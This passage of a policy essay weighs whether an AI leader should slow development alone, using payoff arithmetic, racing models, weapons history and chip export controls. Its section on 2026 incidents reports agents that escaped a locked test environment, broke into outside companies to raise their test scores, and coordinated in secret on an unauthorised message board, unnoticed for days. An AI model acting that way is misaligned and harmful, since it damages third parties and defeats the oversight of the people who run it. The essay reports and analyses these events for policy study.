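A government could make its restraint more convincing and reduce the overhang by limiting what piles up during a pause. But a leader that cannot quickly restart training is more exposed if a rival keeps going.

The most drastic option is to destroy chips. AI Futures Project proposed this for an international agreement, under the name mutually assured compute destruction, so that neither side could use its stockpile to race ahead if the agreement collapsed. A country acting alone would be foolish to destroy its own chips, since it would lose both its means of catching up and the service its customers use.

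Using the chips for other work reduces the overhang less than it seems to. If 70% of compute had to serve outside customers, as the group proposes, little of it would sit idle, but a company could move it back to training once the rule ended. Customers would complain, which would make the switch somewhat harder.

Building fewer data centres would be a middle course. New sites usually take a year or two to build, although xAI equipped its first large site, in a disused factory in Memphis, in about four months. A country that had stopped building could restart training on its existing chips within days but would need much longer to make up the computing power it had forgone. If its stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a one-year freeze would leave it with 40% of the chips it could have had.

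Customers might not notice for some time if a company stopped research into stronger models. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on that research. If it moved all of that compute to serving customers, the share serving them would rise from 36% to 100%, or about 2.8 times as much. If demand for existing models grew 2.5 times a year, the company would not need new data centres for about 13 months. This assumes that customers keep wanting the older models, which is doubtful if rivals are selling better ones.

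The financial cost of a freeze depends on which contracts companies have already signed. In 2025 Oracle reportedly agreed to supply OpenAI with 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity for about $300 billion over roughly five years, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. A company with such a contract would still owe that money if a freeze kept it from using the capacity, unless it could cancel. A company that had not yet signed would save the rent and lose only the profit it hoped to make. A freeze on new contracts alone would be far cheaper, but existing orders would keep adding chips for a year or more.

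A firm that froze construction alone would probably achieve little, because chipmakers cannot meet demand and would sell the firm's share to competitors. A national freeze would stop domestic rivals from taking those chips, but some could go to foreign developers unless the government also restricted exports.

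## When the technology endangers its own developer

A leader that slows AI development gives up sales and part of its lead, but it may also gain protection from its own technology, a benefit few states gained by disarming. A bomb in storage mainly threatens other people, but an AI system that escaped control would start out on its developer's computers, close to the developer's code and passwords, so the developer would be among the first at risk. If developing frontier AI endangers the developer whatever rivals do, slowing alone could be worthwhile even if nobody followed.

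### Weapons that could harm their owners

Germ weapons are the closest parallel. When Nixon renounced them, he warned that they "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations". His advisers had discussed the danger about four weeks earlier, on 30 October, according to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using germ weapons first, but thought it would then use nuclear weapons as well. Henry Kissinger, who chaired the meeting, asked why it would need germ weapons in that case. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would depend on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy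 replied that the population could be prepared.

Nobody in the room claimed to have the control Kissinger was asking about. But the United States probably gave up germ weapons more because of their low military value than for fear of infecting its own side, since most agents in its arsenal, such as anthrax, do not readily spread from person to person. In a summary of the wider review, National Security Council staff wrote that the country had no coherent policy on chemical and biological warfare, so officials had no settled doctrine to defend.

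Other episodes suggest that harm to one's own side rarely stops a programme that leaders value. In 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah killed about 6,000 sheep, and in July 1969 a leak on Okinawa sickened more than 20 Americans. Nixon halted production that year but kept the stockpile. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, but the Soviet programme carried on. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate of one accidental infection for every 100 full-time years of work in American laboratories that handle dangerous germs. At that rate, a laboratory with 500 full-time workers would have about five infections a year.

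Fallout was a second partial parallel. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout reached American servicemen, Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout from tests in Nevada also got into American milk. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop the atmospheric tests that were harming their own people, but they went on improving their weapons with hundreds more tests underground.

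Only one weapon has seemed to threaten everyone, including its makers, in a single test. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them stayed uneasy until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. Officials went ahead because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. AI researchers who worry about losing control cannot do a comparable calculation.

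### Comparing racing with slowing

A leader deciding whether to race or slow alone can compare the expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe if it races, and *q* the chance if it slows alone. Let *d* and *e* be the corresponding chances that it loses the lead. *C* is the loss from a catastrophe and *L* the loss from falling behind. *L* counts only if there is no catastrophe, because the lead no longer matters after one.

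- Expected loss from racing: pC + (1 − p)dL
- Expected loss from slowing: qC + (1 − q)eL

Slowing alone is better when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

**C(p − q) > L[e(1 − q) − d(1 − p)]**

The left side is the amount by which slowing reduces the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would cause. The right side is the extra expected harm from falling behind.

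In an invented example, racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and slowing a 4% chance. Catastrophe does 100 units of harm to the leader, and losing the lead does 20. If no catastrophe occurs, the leader has a 20% chance of losing its lead if it races and a 40% chance if it slows. Slowing reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by 100 × 0.06 = 6 and increases the expected harm from losing the lead by 20 × (0.4 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 4.08, so the leader should slow. If losing the lead does 40 units of harm, the increase is 8.16 and the leader should race. The two choices are equally good when losing the lead does about 29 units of harm.

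The case for slowing depends less on the size of the risk than on how much slowing would reduce it. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, but expects a slower developer to make the same mistakes a year later, has a high *p* and an equally high *q*. This comparison gives them no reason to slow.

For an ordinary weapon, *p* and *q* are nearly equal, so the left side is close to zero. Nuclear weapons do have accidents, as in 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But a state with thousands of bombs hardly changes that risk by declining to build another. Restraint then makes sense only if the right side is close to zero too, because the weapon is worth little or because holding back barely affects who is ahead. This fits the American germ weapons, which Nixon could give up with little loss while he kept the nuclear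 arsenal. The danger to itself could give a leader in AI a reason to slow that Nixon mostly lacked, even if its lead is far more valuable than his germ bombs were.

A company and a country would also use different numbers in the comparison. A company's owners can lose at most the value of the company and the value they place on their own lives and families, so a company that considers only its finances will set *C* much too low. A government that cares about its citizens counts more of the harm, although it may still ignore deaths abroad.

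### When a rival's risk matters

A rival's AI could also cause a catastrophe that reaches the leader. If the chance of this is *r* whether or not the leader slows, and the rival's accidents are independent of the leader's, both sides of the condition shrink by the same factor, 1 − *r*. The rival's risk then does not affect the decision, however large it is. It does affect the decision if slowing changes it. The table uses the first example, where the leader loses 20 if it loses the lead, and assumes a rival risk of 5% while the leader races.

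| Rival's risk if the leader slows | Gain from slowing (left side) | Cost of slowing (right side) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2% | 8.58 | 4.11 | Slow |
| Stays at 5% | 5.70 | 3.88 | Slow |
| Rises to 7% | 3.78 | 3.72 | Almost equal |
| Rises to 10% | 0.90 | 3.49 | Race |

A rise of two percentage points in the rival's risk is enough to cancel the benefit of cutting one's own by six, because the chance of losing the lead also rises.

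### Models of races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how teams competing to build the first very powerful AI would behave if each faced this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Enmity ranges from 0, if a team does not mind a rival's success, to 1, if it minds that as much as a disaster. It corresponds roughly to *L* divided by *C*.

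The table applies the paper's formulas with a maximum capability of 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as skimping on safety.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams always raises the chance of disaster, and adding teams usually does. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities raises it too. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak as well. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, but neither is ever safer than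 teams knowing nothing, even about themselves.

In the model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to it for two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning then depends on its lead in score and on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead counts. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

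The effect of information also depends on luck. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. In the simulations, public information is the more dangerous kind only above a decisiveness of about 6. By this reasoning, OpenAI's proposal that developers publish comparable scores would make the race safer as long as small leads do not settle it. Small leads plausibly don't settle it today, when followers catch up within months, but they could if AI began to improve itself.

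Emery-Xu and colleagues also model disasters caused by the loser's tests. This makes both states in the model more careless, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A democracy that values avoiding disaster also cuts more corners when its rival is an autocracy that cares less about avoiding it. To illustrate the model, the researchers note that physicists published openly on fission while the bomb looked remote, and that by 1944, when success looked likely, the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of American output. These examples fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them.

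### When safety work backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy its most capable version and run a higher risk of a disaster that harms both. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the weaker state holds back, and above about 20% the stronger one does too.

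Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to take a gamble they had been avoiding, and the overall danger would rise. Further improvements would lower it again. This effect is less likely between bitter rivals, because they already deploy risky versions and safer ones can only help. An AI company could in principle have the same effect on a cautious rival by publishing a partial fix for loss of control. The result assumes that states know the odds and respond to them precisely, which no government does.

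In the same model, a follower is dangerous when it is behind but could still win by cutting corners, and badly wants to avoid losing. A state far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can be careful. A leader that slows down could therefore give a hopeless follower a chance of winning, or let a desperate one draw level and have less reason to cut corners.

Stafford and his co-authors also tried a version in which a disaster mainly harms the state that deploys the technology. This is their closest case to a technology that endangers its own developer, and their main results still held. A state no longer had a reason to rush to pre-empt its rival's reckless attempt, but it still took risks to win. They mention that flying accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people while the US military was rapidly changing its aircraft during the Second World War.

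An experiment on individuals also counts against the idea that a private risk is enough to make competitors careful, though people playing a game for money are a weak guide to governments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk that fell only on the person who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as willingness to take risks. An earlier mathematical model, *To regulate or not* (2019), also places the risk only on developers who skip safety.

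### Why two willing firms may fail to stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

The payoff condition can produce the same attitude. In the second example, where losing the lead costs 40, the leader should race if its rival races. Suppose that when the rival slows, the leader's chance of losing its lead falls to 20% if the leader also slows and to 5% if it races. The right side of the condition becomes 40 × (0.2 × 0.96 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 5.88, slightly less than 6, so the leader should slow. Each firm would then stop if the other did, so they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma,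 in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed, and each may stop for good at any time. The danger depends on the most advanced technology either has reached. A firm continues while the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it carries. If another month of progress raised future profits by 3% and carried a 1% chance of disaster, the firm would continue. Once the gain fell below 1%, it would want to stop, provided the other firm stopped too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows the second will follow.

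When news of a stop travels slowly, neither firm can count on its rival to follow, and both may race until disaster. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either race or stop immediately. With high trust, two sensible firms will almost certainly stop. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, since a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

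Two features of the model fit AI badly. In the model, stopping is permanent, but an AI developer can restart training within days. The model's danger also depends only on the frontier, so a firm that stops alone while an equal rival continues does not reduce the danger. That is probably partly true of AI. A system that could spread across the internet would threaten everyone, but one that sabotaged its developer's code or leaked its secrets would mostly harm that developer.

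### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet while the company was testing how well they could hack. They broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

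Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's and Google's models also got into outside systems during tests in 2026, so the problem was not confined to one careless company.

These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of agents for days without noticing, and that agents will use forbidden means to reach an assigned goal. They are also evidence that agents can cooperate unprompted, since these agents shared information and divided up the work without being told to. They make the early steps of a loss of control look less speculative than they did in 2025.

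The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The developers had set the agents hacking tasks, and none of the accounts describes an agent trying to avoid being switched off or to gain lasting power. The developers could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. Estimating *p* from the incidents would also require knowing how many similar tests ended without an escape and how much worse the outcomes would have been with stronger models. The second unknown matters because models are getting better at hacking. Axios reports that Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

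The first people harmed were also outsiders. Hugging Face and Modal Labs had their systems broken into, while OpenAI suffered embarrassment and paused training afterwards. An AI system that escapes starts on its developer's computers, but it may do its worst damage elsewhere. Small incidents of this kind are more like pollution than self-harm, and a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on others.

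The break-in changed what Sam Altman believed about the risk. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

### How much experts disagree about catastrophe

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 50. In a survey published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among people with a strong record of predicting world events was 0.38%, and months of debate between the two groups did little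 to narrow the difference.

Prominent individuals differ even more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has called the danger smaller than that of an asteroid strike, while Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. These estimates are opinions, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

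The payoff condition shows how high a risk estimate must be for slowing alone to be worthwhile. The table uses the example's chances of losing the lead (20% and 40%) and its assumption that slowing removes 60% of the risk.

| How much worse a catastrophe is than losing the lead | Slowing alone pays if the risk from racing is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 36% |
| 2.5 times as bad | 14% |
| 5 times as bad | 7% |
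| 50 times as bad | 0.7% |

Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 5 times as bad as losing the lead would race if they accepted the median researcher's estimate of 5%, and slow down if they accepted Hinton's. Someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad would slow down on either estimate, and race only if they accepted the forecasters' 0.38%. People may therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to slow AI, because they differ over how bad it would be for a rival to win.

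All these estimates cover AI in general over decades, so one developer's share of the risk is lower. That may be why Amodei's 25% has led to a delay of weeks, not years. If the whole 25% came from Anthropic and slowing removed most of it, he would favour a much longer slowdown by this arithmetic. He evidently expects rivals to produce much of the risk whatever Anthropic does.

### Accidents in a rival's laboratory

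A leader that takes precautions may still be harmed by someone else's mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence across 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all.

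Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, and if one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the total falls only to about 20%. The cautious developer is still safer, but most of the risk remains. Most of those 72 projects had little chance of reaching the frontier, though, so the relevant number of developers is probably closer to five than to 72.

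Whether slowing changes the rivals' risk is harder to judge, and the answer in the earlier table depends on it. A rival that sees a chance to take the lead might hurry and skip precautions. A rival that copies the leader would have less to copy, so its own dangerous models would arrive later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that people who favour racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma and forget that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a leader that slows lowers the risk abroad as well as at home. The Soviet germ programme is a reason for doubt, since it grew after the United States had stopped its own.

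A leader can also try to reduce a rival's risk directly by sharing safety methods. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI safety methods range from simple tests, which developers can publish, to changes in how a model is trained, which would be hard to share with a competitor because they would reveal how the model works. By Stafford's reasoning, a partial fix could also encourage the competitor to deploy a model it had been holding back.

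### A prize that might be decisive

Some people think that the first country to build AI far beyond human abilities would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way in every kind of conflict and keep that power indefinitely. *L* would then be enormous. If losing the lead were as bad as the catastrophe, the right side of the first example would be 20.4 and the left side 6, so even a developer that feared its own AI would race.

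Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that such an advantage is possible. To gain it, a country would have to reduce the harm from a rival's retaliation to a level it could accept, which against a nuclear power means finding or stopping nearly every missile. But they stress that rivals may believe in it anyway. A government convinced that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

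Racing for a decisive prize therefore adds a danger that the payoff condition leaves out. In the second example, losing the lead counts as a loss of 40, and racing is better. If racing also brought a three-percentage-point chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, *p* would rise to 13%. The left side of the condition would then be 9 and the right side 8.4, so slowing would be better. A small chance of war can outweigh a valuable lead, although nobody knows how likely racing is to provoke one.

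Patell and Guest propose that the United States promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They explain that the promise alone would be hard to believe, because a government that would gain hugely by breaking it could keep quiet until it was strong enough to do so, and its leaders or their aims could change in the meantime. Slowing AI development is a different measure, which would delay the moment when the promise is tested.

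A lead is also worth less to a rival that cannot control the AI it builds. The usual argument about the prize assumes that the winner's AI obeys the winner. If the leader's system has a 10% chance of escaping control, a rival that cuts more corners presumably faces a higher chance, and in some cases it will overtake the leader and still win nothing.

### Governments that do not believe in the danger

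Leaders act on the risks they believe in. Kissinger could ask about epidemics because everyone at the table knew how disease spreads. Officials considering a slowdown in AI have to choose between experts whose estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to one in four, and they hear just as often that their country must not fall behind. OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, quoted by Axios, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June suggests that the US government acts faster on foreign misuse, a danger it recognises, than on loss of control.

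Governments also have money at stake, which would give officials who doubted the risk a strong reason to keep doubting it. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Muhammad Amir concludes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that a pause will fail because each government must give up an advantage and trust its rivals to do the same. He prefers restraints that help whoever adopts them, regardless of what rivals do. One is a rule that a person must authorise any use of lethal force, since an army whose machines can escalate on their own endangers itself first. The other is a direct line of communication between rival powers for use when automated systems raise an alarm.

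His distinction is useful, but he is too quick to put slowing on the wrong side of it. When the payoff condition holds, a slowdown also helps whoever adopts it, for the same reason his rule on lethal force does. The adopter doesn't need to trust its rival, only to believe that its own system might escape and that more time would make this less likely. That belief is hard to form, and a government that reads only its own developers' assurances is unlikely to form it.

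## Control of advanced chips as leverage over rivals

A country that slows its AI development for its own safety still has to worry about a rival that carries on. States that renounced weapons could seldom stop a rival from continuing. When Nixon gave up germ weapons, the United States could not keep the Soviet Union from making them, because any country with a drug industry has the equipment. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, and their supply chain has several chokepoints, stages with so few suppliers that they can deny their product to others. Companies in the United States and allied countries control nearly all of these chokepoints, so if the United States slowed down, it could try to slow China too.

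A firm that slows alone has no such power. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter export controls, but only governments can impose them.

### Earlier attempts to withhold a key input

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy up the world's uranium ore. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. He was wrong, because the Soviet Union got ore from mines it opened in occupied Europe.

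Later controls on nuclear exports worked better and are the nearest parallel to chip controls. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then agreed on a list of nuclear items to sell only under international safeguards. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1978 the United States also pressed France into dropping the sale of a plutonium extraction plant to Pakistan.

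Pakistan turned to centrifuges instead, using designs that A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European firms. It tested bombs in 1998. Denial made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, but Pakistan's government was determined and built it anyway.

Suppliers could also offer access in return for restraint. In the 1950s the United States began selling reactor technology and enriched fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully. Cheap American fuel made Sweden's own reactor programme, which could have produced plutonium for bombs, much less attractive.

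Chip controls are harder to sustain than nuclear export controls for two reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate as nuclear suppliers because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas chip controls set the leading AI power and its allies against the second-leading one. The nuclear suppliers were also mostly holding back newcomers, while China already has developers within months of the frontier.

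### The chip supply chain, step by step

The chip supply chain is narrow and specialised, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) points out, which makes chips easier to control than ideas. Under the United States' foreign direct product rule, even a chip that a foreign factory makes with American tools or designs can need an American licence.

The chip supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Older deep ultraviolet machines can print patterns nearly as fine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. China bought many of these older machines before the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of the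 best ones in 2023.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, urges governments to close the remaining gaps in the rules on these older machines, including the rules on servicing them. Restricting servicing is useful because it affects equipment that China already owns. The EUV chokepoint will not last forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

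The next stage is fabrication. TSMC in Taiwan makes the best chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips with the older lithography machines. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip in 2026, and the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its most advanced capacity.

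Even so, Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Anthropic has an interest in figures that show the controls working. Huawei has also gotten around the controls before. TSMC made chips for Huawei that another company had ordered, more than two million by one estimate, before it noticed in 2024.

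An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States barred sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Chinese manufacturers are learning to make it but cannot yet do so at scale, which may limit Huawei's output as much as SMIC's capacity does.

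Design is the weakest chokepoint because Huawei and Cambricon already design usable AI chips in China. Nvidia still leads, and American companies supply most chip-design software. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of this software to China, then lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a trade deal.

The last stage is access to finished chips through the cloud. A company that cannot buy chips can rent time on them in someone else's data centre.

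| Stage | Who holds it | China's position | How long the hold may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Prototype | Probably until about 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind it | SMIC makes less advanced chips in smaller numbers | Already partial; the gap in volume may last as long as the one in EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Early production | A few years |
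| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei and Cambricon design their own | Mostly gone |
| Cloud access | Data centres with American chips | Rents abroad | As long as American chips are better and the rules hold |

### H200 sales to China

The United States restricted chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and began barring its best AI chips from China in 2022. Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, are still barred. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell.

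The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule lets officials approve such sales case by case. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Independent testers in the United States must check the chips, and the government charges a 25% tariff as they pass through (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

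*Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* (Tech Trenches) reports that Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

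Beijing itself was holding back most of the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, a Reuters report, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. Huawei planned to make about that many of its best chip in all of 2026, and each H200 is more powerful. The government was apparently willing to forgo that computing power to protect Huawei's market.

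### Cloud rental and smuggling

Chinese developers relied more on renting chips. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for its offices abroad, but left unclear whether a foreign data centre could rent chips to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that much of the computing went to Chinese customers.

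A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, although BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Sites linked into one network count together.
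- Data centres that already sell that much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements.
- Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's order is harmless, which makes Huawei's old trick with TSMC harder to repeat.

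The limit on rented computing equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 750 chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 calculations, the training threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. A Chinese company could rent 750 chips at each of several sites, but it is difficult to train one large model across sites with no fast link between them.

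Smuggling is harder to measure. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting they were trained on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can show which chips a developer used, but not whether it smuggled them or rented them abroad.

The government has been slow to act on suspected diversion. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities. The controls are much tighter on paper than a year ago, but how well the government will enforce them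 is still unknown.

### What the compute ratios count

Published estimates of the US compute advantage over China range from about 3.5:1 to 50:1, mostly because they count different things. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack 2026, for the research group Forethought) gives one ratio for the two countries and another for single developers. The Institute for Progress compares the leading developers on each side.

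| Ratio | Who estimated it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | AI compute of the two countries |
| 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress | Leading American and leading Chinese developers |
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart |
| 6 or 7 to 1, in 2027 | Rhodium Group | Chips installed in the United States and all compute that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad |
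| 12 to 1, in 2027 | Rhodium Group | The same, if the United States strictly enforces tighter controls |
| 11 to 1 | A study that Anthropic cites | American compute and that of China's AI sector, if controls tighten |
| 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Calculated from Anthropic's percentages | A year's output of Nvidia and of Huawei |

The last row is the highest because it leaves out every American chip that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. It measures how far China is from replacing those chips, and is a poor guide to how much compute China has now.

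The national ratio of 9 to 1 and the single-developer ratio of 3.5 to 1 are consistent if each American developer has a smaller share of its country's compute than its Chinese counterpart has of China's. For example, if a Chinese developer had 20% of China's compute, its American counterpart would have about 8% of America's. That is plausible, because several large American developers share the national total with cloud companies and their many customers.

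The national ratio also fits the 16 to 1 ratio for leading developers as groups if the American group holds a larger share of its country's compute than the Chinese group does, say 54% against 30%. But 16 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 are hard to reconcile. If both compare typical single developers, they contradict each other. If 16 to 1 compares whole groups, the American group would need more than four times as many developers as the Chinese one, but China has at least as many. The two estimates probably rest on different Chinese companies or different kinds of compute. Alibaba, for example, owns far more data centres than a start-up such as Moonshot. Someone who trusts the higher ratio will think the United States has much more room to slow down.

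In Rhodium's figures for 2027, strict enforcement doubles the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. The United States could therefore cut off up to half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have that year by ending their rental abroad, smuggling and licensed H200 purchases. The true share may be lower, because part of the increase in the ratio would come from American buyers getting some of the chips that China lost.

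### Slowing down while denying chips

The United States could use this leverage by slowing its own AI development and cutting China's supply of chips at the same time, so that China cannot overtake it. Rhodium attributes this approach to Anthropic and many supporters of tough controls, who it says believe the United States can safely pace its own development only if China slows down in parallel.

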